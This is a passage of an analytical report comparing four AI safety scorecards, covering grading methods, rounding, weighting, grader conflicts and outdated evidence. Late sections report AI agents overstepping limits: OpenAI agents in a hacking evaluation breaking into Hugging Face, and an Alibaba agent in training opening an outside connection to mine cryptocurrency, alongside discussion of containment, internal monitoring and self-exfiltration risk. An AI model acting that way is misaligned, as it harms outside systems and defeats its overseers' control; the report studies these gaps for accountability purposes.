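The finding is therefore accurate but somewhat harsh. Wet-lab trials are slow and expensive, and companies now replace their flagship models every few months, so a trial for every model is probably too much to ask. It would be reasonable to expect a company to run trials periodically and explain why the latest result still applies. That explanation matters most when the result is reassuring, as Active Site's was.

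The second gap is independent review, where the entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned". The institute writes in its summary that "almost no company" has genuinely independent review, but its sheets list none. Illinois's SB 315 may eventually supply some. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor judges whether the company followed its own safety framework and met related duties, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

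External testing is more common, although the testers' independence varies. OpenAI told the institute that it had no financial ties to three of its evaluators: CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and METR (which did not test GPT-5.5 directly). It did not name Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio among them. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the findings. Google DeepMind also pays its testers and gives the same assurance. Anthropic and Meta did not specify their financial arrangements.

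Payment alone is a weak reason to distrust a result, because specialist testing costs money and a rule against payment would leave most of it to governments. Developers' control over publication is probably a greater worry. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish what they found before release, and OpenAI has the final say on what appears in its system cards. METR, which published after such a review, said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. Google DeepMind publishes only its own summary of the testers' findings. The UK's AI Security Institute could publish its findings on Opus 4.7, but only after Anthropic had reviewed and possibly redacted them.

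Outside testers' access also varied. OpenAI and Meta gave some testers a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind switched off the relevant filters but left that training in place, so its testers may have learned less about what the model could do. At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest any outside tester had access was between two and three weeks.

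The third gap is in testing before internal use. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only after many OpenAI teams were using the model. That would be too late if the model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. The institute therefore recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use.

The institute mistakenly wrote in its summary that only OpenAI disclosed this timing. In its survey answer, which appears in the same document, Meta said that outsiders had finished before broad internal deployment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave no timing. OpenAI drew criticism for a frank answer, and Meta got no visible credit for a better one. A grade for disclosure alone would put both ahead on this question. But the panel also graded practice, which gives a company that knows this a reason to leave an awkward question blank.

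The grading of Google has a similar problem. The grading sheet credits Google with describing all the changes it made to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations. But in the survey, Google said that it had made very minor changes and that the model's summary card did not mention them. It pointed instead to the fuller report for the earlier model. The changes may have been trivial, but the sheet gave Google more credit for disclosure than its survey answer supports.

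### Whether 2.28 is a C or a C+

The institute's main table lists OpenAI's grade as a C, with an arrow marking a fall from C+ in the previous edition. The results chapter lists a C+ for the same score of 2.28, which is 0.02 points below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

The other scores show that the table is right. Anthropic's 2.66 gets a C+, though it is only 0.04 below a B-, and xAI's 0.65 gets an F, though it is only 0.05 below a D-. The institute evidently rounds each score down to a letter grade, which makes 2.28 a C.

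Rounding to the nearest letter would be just as reasonable, and it would change six of the nine overall grades.

| Company | Published score | Letter in the table | Nearest letter | Average of the six domain letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | 0.57 |
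| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | 0.68 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.12 |

The institute's finding that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, depends on how it rounds grades. If it rounded to the nearest letter, only Mistral would fail.

The last column shows what happens when a reader tries to rebuild the overall score from the published domain letters. For OpenAI:

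(2.3 + 2.0 + 2.3 + 1.3 + 2.0 + 2.7) ÷ 6 = 2.10

This is 0.18 below the published score, and the result is too low for every other company as well, because the institute averages the unrounded domain scores, while the published letters are rounded down. For example, a domain score of 2.6 appears as a C+, which the reader counts as 2.3.

An F is the least precise grade because it covers every score from zero to just under 0.7. Mistral has five Fs and a D-. Its six domain scores average 0.33, so they must add up to about 2. The D- can account for at most 1 of that, which leaves at least about 1 point for the other five domains. Some reviewers therefore gave Mistral better than an F in domains where its published grade is F. Similarly, Z.ai ranks just above Alibaba Cloud overall, although Z.ai's domain grades are worse.

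A single reviewer can also move a company across a grade boundary. If six reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI from a C to a B, the domain score would rise by a sixth of a point and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.028, which would be enough to make OpenAI's overall grade a C+. Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI and the 0.69-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta are much less sensitive to such changes than the letter grades are.

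### Information Sharing is mostly about other information

Despite its name, the Information Sharing domain has no indicator for whether a company published its test results. Two of its ten indicators concern the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and the company's description of how the model should behave. Five record whether the company took part in voluntary schemes, such as the institute's own survey, or signed statements, such as a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The remaining three cover reports of serious incidents, leaders' public statements about extreme risks, and the company's stance on regulation.

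The grades reflect more than disclosure. Anthropic has the highest, a B+, and is the only company to publish both its system prompts and a behaviour specification. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a B-, although OpenAI publishes only the specification and Google DeepMind publishes neither. Reviewers also graded companies on their political activity, criticising OpenAI for shifting its position on state laws and Google DeepMind for a gap between its chief executive's public warnings and Google's lobbying.

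These are legitimate things to grade, but a company could move from a D to a B here without publishing any evaluations. Risk Assessment is a better guide to how openly a company reports its evaluations, though it also grades the quality of the testing.

### Weakened promises to pause

Companies' safety frameworks once included promises to stop unilaterally if a model approached certain red lines. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned these promises. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Reviewers thought that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitment and that Meta had also retreated.

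One reviewer argued that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because if every company may relax its rules when a competitor does, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Russell goes further on the Future of Life Institute's web page for the index, where he accuses companies of planning to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. The evidence in the index shows that companies have given themselves permission to do so, but not that they plan to.

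The companies have a serious counterargument that if one of them stops alone, less careful competitors may overtake it and the world may be no safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all endorsed some form of joint pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China and the United States, stop together on terms that each can verify. The institute objects that these proposals don't define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

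That objection holds even if the companies are right about stopping alone. A conditional promise can still be precise by naming the test result that triggers a pause and the competitor behaviour that cancels it. Without such detail, an outsider who reads that a model crossed a threshold no longer knows what the company has promised to do.

Anthropic still got a B- for Safety Frameworks, the highest grade in that domain, because reviewers considered its framework the most detailed. Since the institute sets no weights, nobody outside the panel can tell how much the weaker promise lowered Anthropic's grade.

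### Four editions since 2024

In the first edition, published in November 2024, seven experts graded six companies in six domains. The second and third editions followed in July and December 2025. For the fourth, the institute kept 35 indicators from the December edition and added two, on serious incidents and military use. The fourth edition also added Mistral to the companies graded and Trager to the panel.

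Between the last two editions, Meta rose from D to D+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D-, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud kept their grades. If the institute used the same grade cutoffs in December, xAI and DeepSeek fell substantially, by at least 0.35 and 0.53 points, while OpenAI may have lost as little as 0.02.

A lower overall grade doesn't necessarily mean worse testing or reporting. Both new indicators belong to Current Harms, where xAI received an F after reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. Apart from remarks such as OpenAI's move into first place for Risk Assessment, the Summer report compares the editions only by overall letter grade, so it doesn't show whether evaluation reporting in general improved in those seven months.

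The Future of Life Institute intends to publish the index twice a year, so a Winter 2026 edition is due. On 2 December 2026, the institute's home page still listed only the Summer edition among recent projects.

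## What the four scorecards show when read together

Only the AI Safety Index has graded models from 2026, but its grades are easier to interpret next to the other three scorecards. Five companies appear on all four: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (including its lab, Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. The table gives each company's overall result on each scorecard, then its result for evaluations, which is the published Risk Assessment grade for the AI Safety Index and a recalculation from the relevant criteria alone for the other three.

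| Scorecard and date | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford index, December 2025 | Overall (of 100) | 46 | 35 | 41 | 31 | 14 |
| | Evaluation questions (of 14) | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| | Model graded | Claude 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 | Grok 3 |
| AI Lab Watch, 13 July 2025 | Overall | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| | Risk assessment and information sharing | 42% | 32% | 25% | 1% | 7% |
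| SaferAI, December 2025 | Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| | Nine evaluation criteria | 55% | 40% | 24% | 22% | 10% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| | Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| | Model graded | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta's Muse Spark | Grok 4.1 |

AI Lab Watch and SaferAI don't grade particular models. SaferAI's scores predate Anthropic's current framework, but the Future of Life Institute mentions a July 2026 update to SaferAI's ratings, so SaferAI's website may have newer figures.

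### Where the rankings agree

The four scorecards' overall results rank eight of the ten possible pairs of companies in the same order. Anthropic comes first on all four and xAI last. The two pairs whose order varies both include Google. The Stanford index and AI Lab Watch rank Google above OpenAI, while SaferAI and the AI Safety Index rank it below. SaferAI also puts Google one point behind Meta, but the other three put Google ahead.

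On evaluations alone, Google never scores higher than OpenAI. It comes closest with the panel, which gave both companies a C+, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads the domain and Google is slightly behind. News coverage can make the difference harder to see. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) correctly reports that both companies received a C, but the shared grade doesn't show the 0.27-point gap between them.

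Stelling and colleagues noticed that their scorecard ranked Meta above Google, unlike AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index. They explain that Meta's framework makes firmer commitments to work out how harm could happen and to monitor models after release, whereas Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also count safety research and model cards, which a framework score excludes. This explanation is convincing, although Meta's one-point lead is too small to need much explanation.

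The scorecards are much less consistent about how far apart the companies are. Google's score is 50% of OpenAI's on Stanford's evaluation questions, 60% on SaferAI's evaluation criteria, and nearly 80% on the two relevant categories of AI Lab Watch. The panel gave the two companies the same letter grade.

### Google's four points and its C+

Google earned its four evaluation points on the Stanford index for publishing capability results, a list of risks it considered, a list of its safeguards, and its measures against model theft. None of the four required it to publish the result of a risk test. OpenAI earned the same four points and four more, for publishing risk results, naming the evaluators it contracted, matching safeguards to risks, and measuring how well the safeguards work. A panel of experts gave both companies a C+ for Risk Assessment, which seems odd given this difference.

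The grades differ partly because they are for different models, about a year apart. The Stanford team first scored Gemini 2.5 in July and August 2025. The Future of Life Institute panel's closest edition is from July 2025, and its Risk Assessment grades look more like Stanford's.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B | C+ |
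| Google | C- | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D- |

In July 2025 Google was third, one step below OpenAI. It rose two steps by December and has kept that grade since. The three-way tie arose because Anthropic and OpenAI fell from B to C+ between the last two editions.

Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in December 2025, six received a lower Risk Assessment grade the following July, and it isn't clear why. All six might have tested their newer models less well, but stricter grading seems at least as likely, especially as the panel had gained a member. Google's grade stayed at C+, which would represent a real improvement relative to the others if the panel became stricter, and no change if it didn't.

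Dates don't fully explain the difference, since a C- in July 2025 is still better than one risk point out of five. The scoring rules also matter, because a panel reviewer can give partial credit for thin or late results, which a yes-or-no question doesn't allow. Google had published some test results on Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemical and biological knowledge, which Stein-Perlman thought weak. It got no Stanford point for risk evaluation, possibly because it published them too long after the release.

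The remaining cause is the difference between disclosure and practice, which one person graded on the same date for AI Lab Watch. In mid-2025 it put Google only three points behind OpenAI on risk assessment, which is mostly practice, but 19 points behind on sharing information about risks. The 2026 panel noticed something similar, since the Future of Life Institute says Google's model cards are less detailed than its rivals', but this was one consideration among many and didn't lower Google's letter grade.

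A lack of cooperation was not a cause. Google wrote its own report for the Stanford team and answered the institute's survey, so it could have given both any missing information.

Google's two results are therefore compatible. The Stanford score is more relevant to how much Google publishes, but it describes a model that Google has since replaced. The C+ is newer, but a company can earn that grade with good tests and a sparse model card.

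### How much depends on the weights

Instead of counting the AI Safety Index's six domains equally, as the institute does, a reader might weight each domain by its number of indicators or look only at Risk Assessment. With the published letters converted to numbers, Anthropic's score weighted by indicators is:

(6 × 2.3 + 9 × 2.7 + 4 × 2.7 + 4 × 1.3 + 4 × 3.0 + 10 × 3.3) ÷ 37 ≈ 2.68

| Company | Equal weights | Weighted by number of indicators | Risk Assessment alone |
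|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.68 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.3 |
| Google | 1.95 | 2.10 | 2.3 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.7 |

No choice of domain weights could reverse the order of these five companies, because in every domain each company's letter grade is at least as good as that of the company below it. The order is the same with equal weights and with weights by indicator, though the top three tie on Risk Assessment alone. Outside this group, the weights do affect the order. xAI comes seventh of nine overall but fifth on Risk Assessment, where Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both have an F.

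Letters hide small differences, however. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on Risk Assessment could be almost 0.4 points. If it is that large, Anthropic must lead by about 0.54 points on average in the other five domains to produce the published overall scores. With the other domains sharing the remaining weight equally, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic only if Risk Assessment carried more than about 57% of the total:

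0.4 × 57% ≈ 0.54 × 43%

Hidden differences could also matter between OpenAI and Google, which have the same letters for Current Harms and Information Sharing.

The Stanford ranking of Anthropic above OpenAI is just as stable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave Anthropic 13 points that OpenAI missed, and gave OpenAI only two that Anthropic missed, for its bug bounty and its policy on deleting user data. The ranking of Google above OpenAI is less stable. Google earned 14 points that OpenAI missed, and OpenAI earned eight that Google missed, four of them on questions about evaluations. Counting each evaluation question three times would put OpenAI ahead, by 51 points to 49.

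Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's scorecard is even more fragile. OpenAI scores higher on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic scores higher on treating and governing them. OpenAI would lead if identification and analysis together carried 60% of the weight instead of half.

Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of Meta and xAI on every scorecard, both overall and on evaluations. Google is always ahead of xAI, and it is ahead of Meta in every evaluation row, though only by a point or two on the Stanford index and SaferAI. The scorecards don't settle whether Anthropic or OpenAI is better on evaluations, because the two companies tie on one, OpenAI narrowly leads on another, and Anthropic leads on the other two. Meta is ahead of xAI on evaluations on every scorecard except AI Lab Watch, where xAI gets more credit for sharing information.

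### Some of the agreement is built in

All four scorecards put Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if four separate teams had gathered their evidence and chosen their criteria independently.

Of the four scorecards, the AI Safety Index borrows the most from the others. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also shared the evidence behind its own ratings. For the Existential Safety domain, the institute used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research and added later papers and companies the record didn't cover. Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall grade, and safety research is one of four indicators in Existential Safety. If reviewers weighted those four equally, about a fifth of the overall grade depends on material from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch.

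The panel did its own scoring and doesn't seem to have simply copied SaferAI's. It gave Google's framework a C and Meta's a C-, while SaferAI ranked Meta's above Google's, although the panel was also looking at newer documents. But if SaferAI's researchers overlooked a relevant passage, the panel might well have missed it too.

There are other borrowings as well. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the claim that Grok 4 exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework. Two of the nine Current Harms indicators in the AI Safety Index are benchmarks from the Stanford centre that publishes the transparency index. These benchmarks measure how models behave, so using them doesn't bring Stanford's disclosure scores into the panel's grades.

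Several of the scorecards also rest on similar ideas about good practice. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Stanford index, was one of the 13 people who wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for whether companies signed that code, and the institute showed reviewers which of the code's provisions matched which indicators. SaferAI's researchers say their criteria resemble some of the code's provisions. A company that organised its reporting around the code might score somewhat better on all three for that reason alone.

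The grades for reporting evaluations are less affected than the overall grades. The institute lists no material from the other scorecards in its Risk Assessment domain, and Stanford's questions predate that edition by more than a year. Still, all four scorecards rely mostly on the same company documents, so they share whatever errors those documents contain.

The scorecards' agreement about what is missing may be more useful than their rankings. In the panel's July 2025 edition, a reviewer complained that companies usually don't explain how a test relates to the risk it is meant to assess. Stein-Perlman had reached much the same view a month earlier after reading the reports himself. SaferAI, which looked only at frameworks, found that most companies set no measurable thresholds. These critics read different kinds of documents and used different methods, so they are less likely to have made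 the same mistake.

### What the scorecards ask about an evaluation

A scorecard has room for only a few criteria on how a company reports a particular test. A reporting standard such as STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, goes into more detail because its purpose is to help readers judge individual evaluations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* cites STREAM among the good practices that informed its evaluation questions.

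The table compares the scorecards on details that an outsider needs to interpret a result like GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on the virology test.

| Detail | Stanford index | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk test results | Published at release | Sharing of information about risks | A promise to publish | Part of the panel's evidence |
| Why the company tests for these dangers | Only a list of risks | No | Reasons for leaving any out | No separate indicator |
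| Elicitation | No | In written analysis | A promise, with methods | How clearly the company explains it |
| What result would be worrying | Whether any threshold is public | In written analysis | Thresholds in words and numbers | In the Safety Frameworks domain |
| Human uplift trials | No | Yes | No separate criterion | Yes |
| Outside testers | Their names | Access, in the 2024 version | Promises about vetting, replication and independence | Access, independence and timing |
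| Means to repeat a test | Code and prompts | Recommended in 2024 posts | A promise of outside replication | No |
| Train-test overlap | For capability tests | No | No | No |

No column covers everything, though the panel can raise matters that no indicator covers. One reviewer criticised companies for not discussing how they choose which risks to test for.

Some details apparently have no criterion on any of the four:

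- *Overlap between training data and dangerous capability tests.* Stanford's question belongs to the group on general capabilities, separate from the risk questions. A developer could answer it in full without checking a single biology test.
- *How the developer calculated the score.* GPT-Rosalind-6, for example, passed OpenAI's threshold for concern only when refusals counted as correct answers. Stein-Perlman has criticised how companies count repeated attempts, but only in his written analysis.
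- *Whether the test conditions match.* The web search that inflated SecureBio's original score for GPT-6 Astra is an example of a mismatch.
- *Tests that the developer ran but didn't publish.* A system card can describe ten evaluations thoroughly and omit the two with the most worrying results.

The last of these is the hardest to grade, because outsiders can't count undisclosed tests. Graders could at least check whether the company says its list is complete. The other three would be easy to add as yes-or-no questions, and a company could answer each in a sentence or two of its system card.

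### How to judge one developer

A reader with one developer to assess can combine the scorecards as follows.

1. Find out which model the developer now offers and whether any scorecard has graded it. If none has, the grades describe only the developer's past record.
2. Decide whether the question is about disclosure, practice or policy. For disclosure, use the 14 evaluation questions on the Stanford index. For practice, use the panel's Risk Assessment grade. For policy, use SaferAI's nine evaluation criteria. Ignore the overall scores.
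3. Treat small gaps as ties. One point on the Stanford evaluation questions, one step on the panel's letter scale, or two or three percentage points from SaferAI shouldn't decide anything.
4. If two scorecards disagree, compare their dates, models and definitions before concluding that one is wrong.
5. Read the evidence as well as the grade: the Stanford team's report on the company, SaferAI's quotations and reasons, the institute's grading sheets, and Stein-Perlman's written analysis.
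6. Open the system card for the current model and pick the danger that matters most for the decision at hand. Look for the version tested, the elicitation, the way the developer calculated the score, the conditions for any comparison, and the result that would have changed the developer's decision. For a chemical or biological test, STREAM offers a more detailed standard to check the card against.
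7. Write down what the card leaves out and ask the developer about it, which sometimes worked for Zhang and colleagues.

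## How far a grade can be trusted

All of that advice assumes the company documents behind the grades are accurate, reasonably complete and current. Graders can do little to confirm that the documents are accurate or complete, and the documents can become outdated within weeks.

### Graders take the company's word

The Future of Life Institute admits it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and "must assume official reports are truthful". It calls this a significant limitation, given what is at stake. The other three scorecards have the same problem.

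For example, the institute records how far each company has put its safety framework into practice. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having most of their policies and safeguards fully in operation, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still working on theirs. Meta had issued its current framework on 7 April 2026, less than two months before the evidence cut-off. All four entries may be accurate, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic and Meta are further along or just describe themselves more generously.

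Where graders have outside evidence, it often conflicts with the company's account. On whistleblowing, the panel could compare company policies with news reports and past incidents, and reviewers found that the record didn't match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. There is much less outside evidence about dangerous capability tests, which usually only the developer and a few invited testers see. At least one company's account of those tests is probably unreliable too. But the whistleblowing cases may make company accounts look less reliable than they are, because newspapers are much more likely to report a fight with a whistleblower than a test that went as described.

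A statement can also mislead without being false. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, xAI announced measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing photographs to show people in revealing clothing. Journalists then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. The announcement covered only the account on X, so it may have been literally true. A system card can mislead in the same way by reporting a reassuring result for one version of a model and leaving out the results for another.

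Under the scorecards' rules, a false or selective report would have different effects on each score.

| Scorecard | A false test result | Leaving out a worrying result | Saying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford index | Earns the same point as a true one | Probably costs nothing if the company publishes other results | No point |
| AI Lab Watch | Could raise the score, unless Stein-Perlman notices a contradiction | Could raise the score, and is harder to notice | Usually looks the same as not testing |
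| SaferAI | No effect, since it grades promises | No effect | 0% on that criterion |
| AI Safety Index | Could raise the grade for Risk Assessment | Could raise the grade for Risk Assessment | Each reviewer decides |

The Stanford index gives a company the same point for reporting an alarming result as for a reassuring one, so faking a reassuring result gains the company nothing. A faked result could raise its grade on the AI Safety Index, which depends partly on how well the company controls serious harm.

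Graders also make mistakes. In its sheet on safety incidents, the institute lists a survey answer under Alibaba Cloud, according to which the company can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours and has held a live emergency drill in the past year. But the institute reports that Alibaba never returned the survey. The answer may belong to Z.ai, which the institute praises for its preparations for incidents. Reviewers who relied on this entry would have given Alibaba credit for another company's work. Because the institute publishes its grading sheets, a careful reader can catch the error.

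### What a blank counts for

A question may appear unanswered because the company did nothing, did something but kept it private, or published an answer that the graders missed. The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. The scorecards differ in how they treat unanswered questions, and the AI Safety Index doesn't treat them consistently.

Stanford and SaferAI use the simplest rule: a company gets no points for an item it says nothing about. This is fair when the score measures what a company discloses or promises, but less fair when a reader takes the score as evidence of what the company does.

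In the AI Safety Index, a company can sometimes benefit from not reporting something. One indicator covers whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. If a company has published nothing on this, the index's staff assume that the public can't train the model. That is sensible for weights, which a company can hardly release in secret, but less so for training services that it might offer privately to selected customers.

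The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of information on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell how much this disagreement affected the results.

A company that answers frankly can fare no better than one that says nothing. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, while the institute's staff found no public mention of such testing for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. All four companies received an F for Risk Assessment. OpenAI said in its survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk, and the institute then publicly recommended that it commit to notifying the authorities. xAI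 skipped the survey for the first time. The staff found no information on whether it would notify governments, and the institute did not raise the issue in its main recommendations to xAI.

None of the four sets of safety benchmarks the institute used in its Current Harms domain had results for Meta's Muse Spark. Meta's D- in that domain therefore depends entirely on other evidence, such as its record on child safety, while the other companies' grades also reflect how their models performed on those benchmarks.

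A low grade based on evidence of bad practice is informative about both the company's practice and its disclosure. If the grade is low only because the company disclosed nothing on that point, it is still a fair criticism of the disclosure, but the company's practice is unknown.

### The graded model may already be old

The grades don't reflect anything companies changed after the 3 June cut-off (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). Some of the evidence was already out of date by then. For three companies, the institute's benchmark tables include newer models than its Risk Assessment domain does. Anthropic and OpenAI also announced new models later in June.

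| Company | Model graded for Risk Assessment | Newer model before or soon after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Fable 5, released in June |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, previewed on 26 June |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.3, in benchmark results by 14 May |
| Z.ai | GLM 5 | GLM 5.1, in benchmark results by 14 May |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview), in benchmark results by 14 May |

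When the institute published its grades in July, at least five of the nine companies had already announced or released a newer model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has published a card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The Stanford index is further behind because it graded o3 and Claude 4.

xAI's overall grade doesn't describe any single model. The institute used Grok 4.1 for risk assessment, Grok 4.2 for questions about privacy and further training, and Grok 4.3 for benchmarks. There are practical reasons for this, as benchmark operators test whatever is available and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 dates from November 2025. But someone choosing whether to use Grok 4.3 should know that the D- for Risk Assessment is for an earlier model.

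A company's habits probably change more slowly than its models, so an old grade is still somewhat useful. But OpenAI's Risk Assessment grade went from C to B to C+ within a year, which suggests that a six-month-old grade could easily be two steps from the one the same panel would give today.

Policy grades, by contrast, stay current until the company rewrites the policy. By June 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had issued new frameworks, so SaferAI's December 2025 scores for them applied to superseded documents. OpenAI's framework still dated from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025, so SaferAI's scores for those two were still current. It is worth checking the framework's date before relying on any of these scores.

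### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened after the panel's cut-off, so the reviewers couldn't have considered it, and it doesn't show that they should have predicted it. It does raise the question of whether any indicator covers *containment*, the measures that keep a model under test from affecting systems outside the test.

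None of the six Risk Assessment indicators covers how companies isolate their tests. The institute's evidence on OpenAI's cyber tests describes the simulated networks the model attacked and the tools it received, including a Linux machine with hacking software already installed, but not how OpenAI isolated the tests. The institute's staff did record that Meta ran sensitive biological and chemical tests on an isolated computer cluster. They mentioned it because the model had no external tools there, which made the results a lower bound on its ability.

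Three indicators in other domains come closer:

- *Risk Treatment* includes containment among the safeguards that a safety framework should describe. It covers the company's written policy, so a good grade wouldn't show that a particular test was secure.
- *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* covers how companies watch for misbehaviour by models they use internally. OpenAI reported a system that monitors all its standard internal coding agents. A special evaluation may not count as a standard deployment.
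- *Major Safety Incidents & Response* covers failures after they happen. It already includes a case at Alibaba, where an agent in training opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught it, and reviewers credited the company for dealing with it properly.

The Hugging Face break-in could therefore count against OpenAI under Current Harms in the next edition. A company that contained its tests well would still get no specific credit for doing so under Risk Assessment.

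This gap matters more because the panel rewards strong elicitation, which makes a model more dangerous if it gets out. A company can raise its elicitation grade with a riskier test and doesn't have to show that the test was secure. Graders could fix this by asking whether the developer isolated its most dangerous tests and whether anyone outside the testing team checked the isolation. eWeek similarly tells business readers that companies need to test the security of the evaluation environment as well as the model's abilities.

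### Ties between graders and graded

Kevin Klyman, one of four researchers who contributed equally to the 2025 Stanford index, joined Google in October 2025, two months before the index came out. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, all the scores were final before he joined, he did no work on the project afterwards, and Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

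These are reasonable precautions, and the results show no sign of favouritism. Google's score fell by six points from the previous edition, and the company earned only half as many evaluation points as OpenAI. Two people scored every question, which limited any one scorer's influence. However, the paper doesn't say when Klyman began discussing the job, and Bommasani leads the index himself. A reviewer from outside the team would have been more convincing.

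Graders also have some less obvious ties to the companies they grade, through the AI models they use. The Stanford team's search agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 and helped gather evidence on Anthropic itself, although the human checks would have limited the effect of any bias. One of the benchmarks in the AI Safety Index uses models from OpenAI and Meta to judge other models' answers. Alibaba's model scored highest on that benchmark, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's, so this doesn't look like a serious problem either.

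The Future of Life Institute has a more direct interest in two of its own indicators, which give companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The institute organised that statement but doesn't mention this in its description of the indicator.

There is a decent case for the survey indicator, since answering the survey puts information on the public record. The statement is harder to justify as a measure of information sharing, because a company could oppose a prohibition and still be completely open about its risks.

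The two indicators have little effect on most grades. If reviewers weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall grade:

2/10 × 1/6 = 1/30

Going from an F to an A+ on both would add about 0.14 points, too little to change the order of the top four companies. But Z.ai leads Alibaba by only 0.01. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba did neither, and this could easily account for Z.ai's higher rank.

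The institute's mission could also affect the grades. It is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it ends its report by arguing that companies should restore their promises to pause. Existential Safety, the domain closest to that mission, has the lowest grades. Averaging the published letter grades for the other five domains instead of all six would raise Anthropic's average from 2.55 to 2.80 and OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.26, but wouldn't change the order of the nine companies. A reader who doesn't share the institute's concerns can therefore discount that domain and still use the ranking.

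The institute's main safeguard is that outside experts assign all the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Some have strong public positions on matters the index grades. Sneha Revanur, for instance, founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and one indicator covers companies' stance on regulation. This isn't a financial conflict, and it would be hard to find an expert with no views on the subject. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. The institute's own staff choose the companies, indicators and evidence, and an independent panel can't fully correct for those choices.

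The other publishers have fewer resources and different ties. Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch without funding, so he had no donor to please, but also no institution to continue the work when he stopped. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42, so readers can set aside G42's score without doubting the other eleven.

### Objections from reviewers and the trade press

One of the AI Safety Index's own reviewers called its Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the damage, because they miss effects such as dependence on chatbots and the concentration of power. It plans to cover more of these effects in later editions.

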